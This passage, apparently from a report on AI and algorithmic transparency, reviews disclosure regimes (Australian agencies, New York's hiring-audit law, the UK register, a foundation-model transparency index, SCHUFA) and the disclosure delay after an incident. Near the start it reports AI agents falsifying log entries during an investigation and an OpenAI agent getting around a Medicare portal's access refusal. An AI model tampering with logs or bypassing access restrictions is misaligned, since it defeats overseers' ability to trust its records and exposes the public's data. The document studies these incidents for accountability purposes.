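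METR estimates that even the larger set covered only a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that an agent had erased evidence successfully. Developers therefore need to keep their logs where the models they are testing cannot change them. The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

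OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which excluded its safeguards, its own inquiry, and how training had produced the behaviour. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited the raw excerpts of reasoning to thirty. METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report states otherwise. It also admits it was aware while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A reader commenting on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making this compulsory for severe incidents.

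That seems right for severe incidents, and Robodebt is a good argument for it. Officials had hidden the legal problem for years, and only an inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath established who had known what. METR's investigation worked because OpenAI cooperated, but a company with more to hide can't be expected to do the same.

### Eighty-four days

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found that one of its agents had entered an Australian government website on 18 June while looking up public spending on medicine. The statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused the agent some of the information, and the agent got around the restriction. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names,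 and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more concerned about the delay. The government received no notice until 10 September, 84 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's account and press reports, makes it possible to divide the delay into parts.

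Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach for about eight weeks, until mid-August. OpenAI then knew about it for nearly four weeks before telling the government in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. It says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An official read the email on 11 September. The agency informed Australia's cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

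Only the middle part of the delay was a failure to disclose. A legal duty to report such incidents within, say, 72 hours of discovering them would have brought the news forward to August. It would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when nobody had looked and so had nothing to report, or made the agency that received the email respond faster. The delay made little difference in this case, but if the agent had copied patient records, the patients would have spent nearly three months unable to protect themselves.

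### Failures that nobody investigates

OpenAI found the June Medicare intrusion only because the July attack on Hugging Face had made it look. If the agents in July had been less conspicuous, the earlier intrusion might still be unknown. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how hard people search, and a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than one that never checks. The same is true of public agencies. Outsiders needed seven years just to get the code to check BOSCO for errors, and most benefits software has no organization like Civio pursuing its code.

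Inquiries also cannot separate the effects of opacity from those of other problems. Officials in Australia, Michigan and South Africa were under pressure to save money, and a government determined to cut spending might have kept even a fully transparent system running. The clearest causal link is in Michigan, where people missed their chance to appeal because they had not received proper notice. It is less certain that Robodebt would have ended in 2017 if the government had published its legal advice, although the scheme would have been much harder to defend.

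Warnings also look clearer after a failure. The staff who let OpenAI's tests continue on 27 June may have dealt with many false alarms that month, and every large agency receives mistaken complaints. To judge how blameworthy it was to ignore a warning, investigators would need to know how often similar warnings were false. They would also need to compare the failures with opaque systems that worked well and transparent ones that did not, but inquiries do not collect such cases.

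Governments could find out how often AI systems fail without anyone noticing by auditing some of them at random. Tax offices audit some returns this way, partly to learn how much cheating their usual methods miss. Each year, an auditor general could choose a few systems by lot, including ones nobody has complained about, and redo a sample of their decisions from the original records. This would also show whether unnoticed failures are more common where the people affected cannot see how the system works.

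## What disclosure rules have produced in practice

Official inquiries usually begin after a system has harmed people. Disclosure rules should help earlier, because they require organisations to tell the public which automated systems they use and how. Researchers and auditors have checked what organisations publish under several of these rules.

### Twenty-three Australian agencies

In Australia, 64 statutes allow government agencies to let computer programs make decisions. The country's freedom of information law, overseen by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they follow in decisions about the public. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that had authority to automate decisions, to see whether a member of the public could find out with fairly simple searches that an agency was automating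 them.

According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine (39 per cent) referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten (43 per cent) did not mention them. Even the four that disclosed did not clearly explain how they used automation, and no agency had published a policy on it.

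The figure of 17 per cent may understate disclosure, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. The OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as news articles, rather than asking the agencies, and concluded that two more were probably automating decisions. The true disclosure rate could be anywhere from 17 per cent, if all 23 agencies automate decisions, to two-thirds, if only those two and the four that disclosed it do. A citizen searching online cannot narrow that range.

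The agencies also had a partial excuse. The OAIC acknowledges that its guidelines did not tell them to disclose automation. It has since drafted new guidelines, which the Department of Education's *Consultation on revisions to part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* says would significantly change the kinds of information agencies publish.

One regulator said on its website that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. The OAIC found that the regulator used a program to calculate the fees it charged, which the website did not mention. The statement could mislead readers even if it was accurate, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. A duty to disclose AI might therefore not cover such a program, and it might not have covered Robodebt either. Australian departments have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency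 statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes research that found many of them hard to locate or uninformative.

### Job applicants in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tools.

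*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that, five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets any of these conditions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The Australian review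 had the same problem.

State auditors examined the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the auditors' December 2025 report, says that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The auditors also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the department. This was a serious failing, because the department mostly waited for complaints.

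### What the published audits leave out

Employers have a reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the audit would give the plaintiff evidence. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may advise companies that breaking the law "is less risky than providing evidence for such litigation".

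The published results may look so good because employers with bad results did not publish them. Each audit reports impact ratios, the same comparison of selection rates that American regulators use, with 0.8 as the warning level. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96 per cent of the ratios in the reports that Wright's students found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers may have abandoned the worst ones before publishing anything, but selective publication would produce the same figure.

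Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published up to November 2024. The city keeps no central register, and some employers or auditors overwrote the earlier audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. The audits often lacked data on applicants' race or sex.

A small example shows why missing data matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or exactly 0.8. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 8 of them. If all 40 were women, the tool really selected 48 of 140 women, and the ratio is

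(48/140) / 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

An employer could publish a figure of 0.8 without lying, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools they examined might fall below the threshold once missing data was taken into account.

The law's measure for tools that score candidates has another weakness. The auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median, so an employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could publish equal shares for men and women and still interview hardly any women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and whether to test it alone or as part of the whole hiring process.

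### Britain's central register

The United Kingdom has a central register, which New York lacks. Since 2022 public bodies have been able to publish records of their algorithmic tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Few did so until the government made publication mandatory. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. Public bodies had therefore published about six in the first two years or so.

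The number of records has since grown. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a private compilation, contains 136 from 73 public bodies. This is good evidence that a legal or administrative duty to publish leads to more published documents than an invitation does.

It is harder to say how complete the register is. The government reports that it met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year. But a department could meet the target while using a tool that had not been identified, and the target left out the public bodies attached to each department. The wider duty does extend to such bodies. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*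 (2026), the duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, and the government is introducing it in stages.

### A hundred questions for AI developers

No government has required AI companies to disclose as much as researchers have asked of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond before the scores became final.

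| Part of the index | Example of a question | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | How much computing power did the final training run use? | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model and its release | Which outside bodies tested the model before release? | 30 | 13.8 |
| Use and effects | What are the largest government contracts for the model? | 36 | 17.8 |

Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so readers of the results cannot tell how much of the test material the model had already seen.

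The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall since 2024 reflects a harder test rather than greater secrecy. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers no longer gave points for vague descriptions of what a model could do. They also scored a different group of companies, six of which had not submitted a report, whereas all 14 companies in the previous edition had.

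A harder test does not fully explain the lower scores, since Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published, as they can when disclosure is voluntary. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. After the researchers sent out their first scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers, and the average rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final figure. A company could also get a point for saying it lacked some information and naming the supplier that had it. This rule is reasonable because a regulator then knows whom to ask, but the public still doesn't have the information.

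### From 250 attributes to twelve

In March 2026, SCHUFA, the German credit agency that had refused to explain OQ's score, replaced a scoring method that used about 250 data attributes with one that uses 12 published criteria.

The EU rulings on credit scoring made a complicated score harder for SCHUFA to keep, though they did not order the company to simplify it. A company that must explain how it reached a score, and cannot use complexity as an excuse, has an easier job with 12 criteria than with 250. If the effect of each factor can depend on each of the others, 250 factors form 31,125 pairs that someone may have to explain, while 12 form 66. SCHUFA may also have wanted to improve its reputation, so the rulings were probably not the only reason it simplified the score.

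People with a bad score can now check their records against a short list of criteria, and can dispute the criteria as well as the entries in their records. This is roughly what Rudin recommends. Her work on tabular data gives some reason to expect the simpler score to predict missed payments nearly as well as the old one, but confirming this would require comparing both scores on the same borrowers. If the new score is less accurate, some reliable borrowers will be refused loans they would otherwise have got.

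### Seeing a fault and being able to act on it

The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned in *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016, that transparency may achieve little when it has no connection to power. If an organisation's misconduct is exposed without consequences, people may become more cynical and the organisation may carry on as before. Robodebt is a good example, since the government kept using income averaging even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it.

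Wright and colleagues make a similar criticism of the New York law. Its drafters expected job seekers to use the audits to decide where to apply, and employers to choose fairer software as a result. But the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, and it does not oblige employers to offer an assessment by a person unless other laws require one, for example because of a disability. A candidate who dislikes the audit results can only look for work elsewhere. Someone who needs a job may not be able to pass one up, and she can't tell whether another employer's human recruiters are more biased, because nobody has to audit them.

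The criticism holds for job seekers, but the same documents are more useful to other people than it implies. The state auditors found their 17 potential problems in audits that employers had published, and they would have had much less to check without the disclosure rule. The city department then agreed to most of their recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It is not yet clear whether the department will enforce the law better.

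SCHUFA and the Houston school district changed the way they scored people after someone took them to court. The British government got its departments to publish records by making publication compulsory. In each case, someone could impose consequences for carrying on as before. The developers in the transparency index face only embarrassment, which seems to have a limited effect. Five of the largest American companies scored in the middle of the table, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

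Australia's freedom of information law gives agencies a reason to publish their rules and practices. An agency must not disadvantage a person because of an unpublished rule or practice if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about it. A claimant who lost money because she had not heard of an unpublished reporting rule might use this provision to get the decision changed. It would not help someone whose problem was a factual error in her own file.

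### Which duties apply, and when

Several of the rules that would bind companies or public bodies more firmly are new or have not yet begun.

| Law | Who must disclose what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers document new models and publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers publish their safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical incidents | 1 January 2026 |
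| EU AI Act, chatbots | Developers ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Spain | Employers inform employees about AI systems at work | October 2026 |
| Australia's amended privacy law | Agencies and companies describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies | 10 December 2026 |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety protocols and report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
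| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and credit | Developers give users instructions, and users tell people that a system helps decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | Developers give users instructions | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the 2026 amendments and also apply to Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. For now, a European who is refused a benefit must rely on data protection law, national law and any information the agency chooses to give her.

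The Australian duty will apply sooner and covers simple software as well as AI. *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) explains that privacy policies must state the kinds of personal information a program uses and the types of decisions it makes. Mondaq notes that the duty extends to programs that substantially shape a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it just by having a person sign the letter. However, a policy that says "we use income data to assess payments" would satisfy much of this requirement without revealing that the agency averages income over the year.

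The two American laws concern the safety of the most capable models. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, and New York will require a report within 72 hours. Neither law would necessarily have made OpenAI tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion any sooner, because both require reports only of serious incidents, and only to the state. California also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, whereas most rules in the table focus more on what to publish than on whether it is true. This ban is useful only if someone can discover that a statement is false.

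### True statements and statements people use

Counting disclosures mostly shows whether an organisation answered a question. The transparency index scored whether each answer was specific enough, without access to the company's computers to check it. The high rate of agreement between scorers shows that they read the answers in the same way, but they would still have awarded a point for disclosing energy use if the company had misstated the figure.

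Equal weighting adds to the problem. A company gets one point for stating how much water it used in training and one for naming the outsiders who tested its model for risks before release. IBM's score of 95 is therefore weak evidence that its models are safer than those of a company that scored 40. One indicator rewards companies for showing users a model's intermediate reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warn could make the reasoning less useful to monitors. A company that withholds the reasoning to keep its models easier to supervise could therefore lose a point.

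Publishing a document does not show that anyone has read it or acted on it. The British Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that in March 2026 the Service analysed how well the published records improve people's understanding of algorithmic tools and their trust in the government's use of them. Understanding is worth measuring, but trust is a poor test of a register because people may trust a false record as readily as a true one. It would be more useful to know whether a lawyer had ever cited a record in an appeal, or a journalist had used one to find a fault.

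State auditors have also criticised New York's city government for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The increase could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly, or only that they are using more AI tools. If an agency used to report 8 of its 10 tools and now reports 16 of its 40, its count has doubled, but the number of tools it has not reported has risen from 2 to 24.
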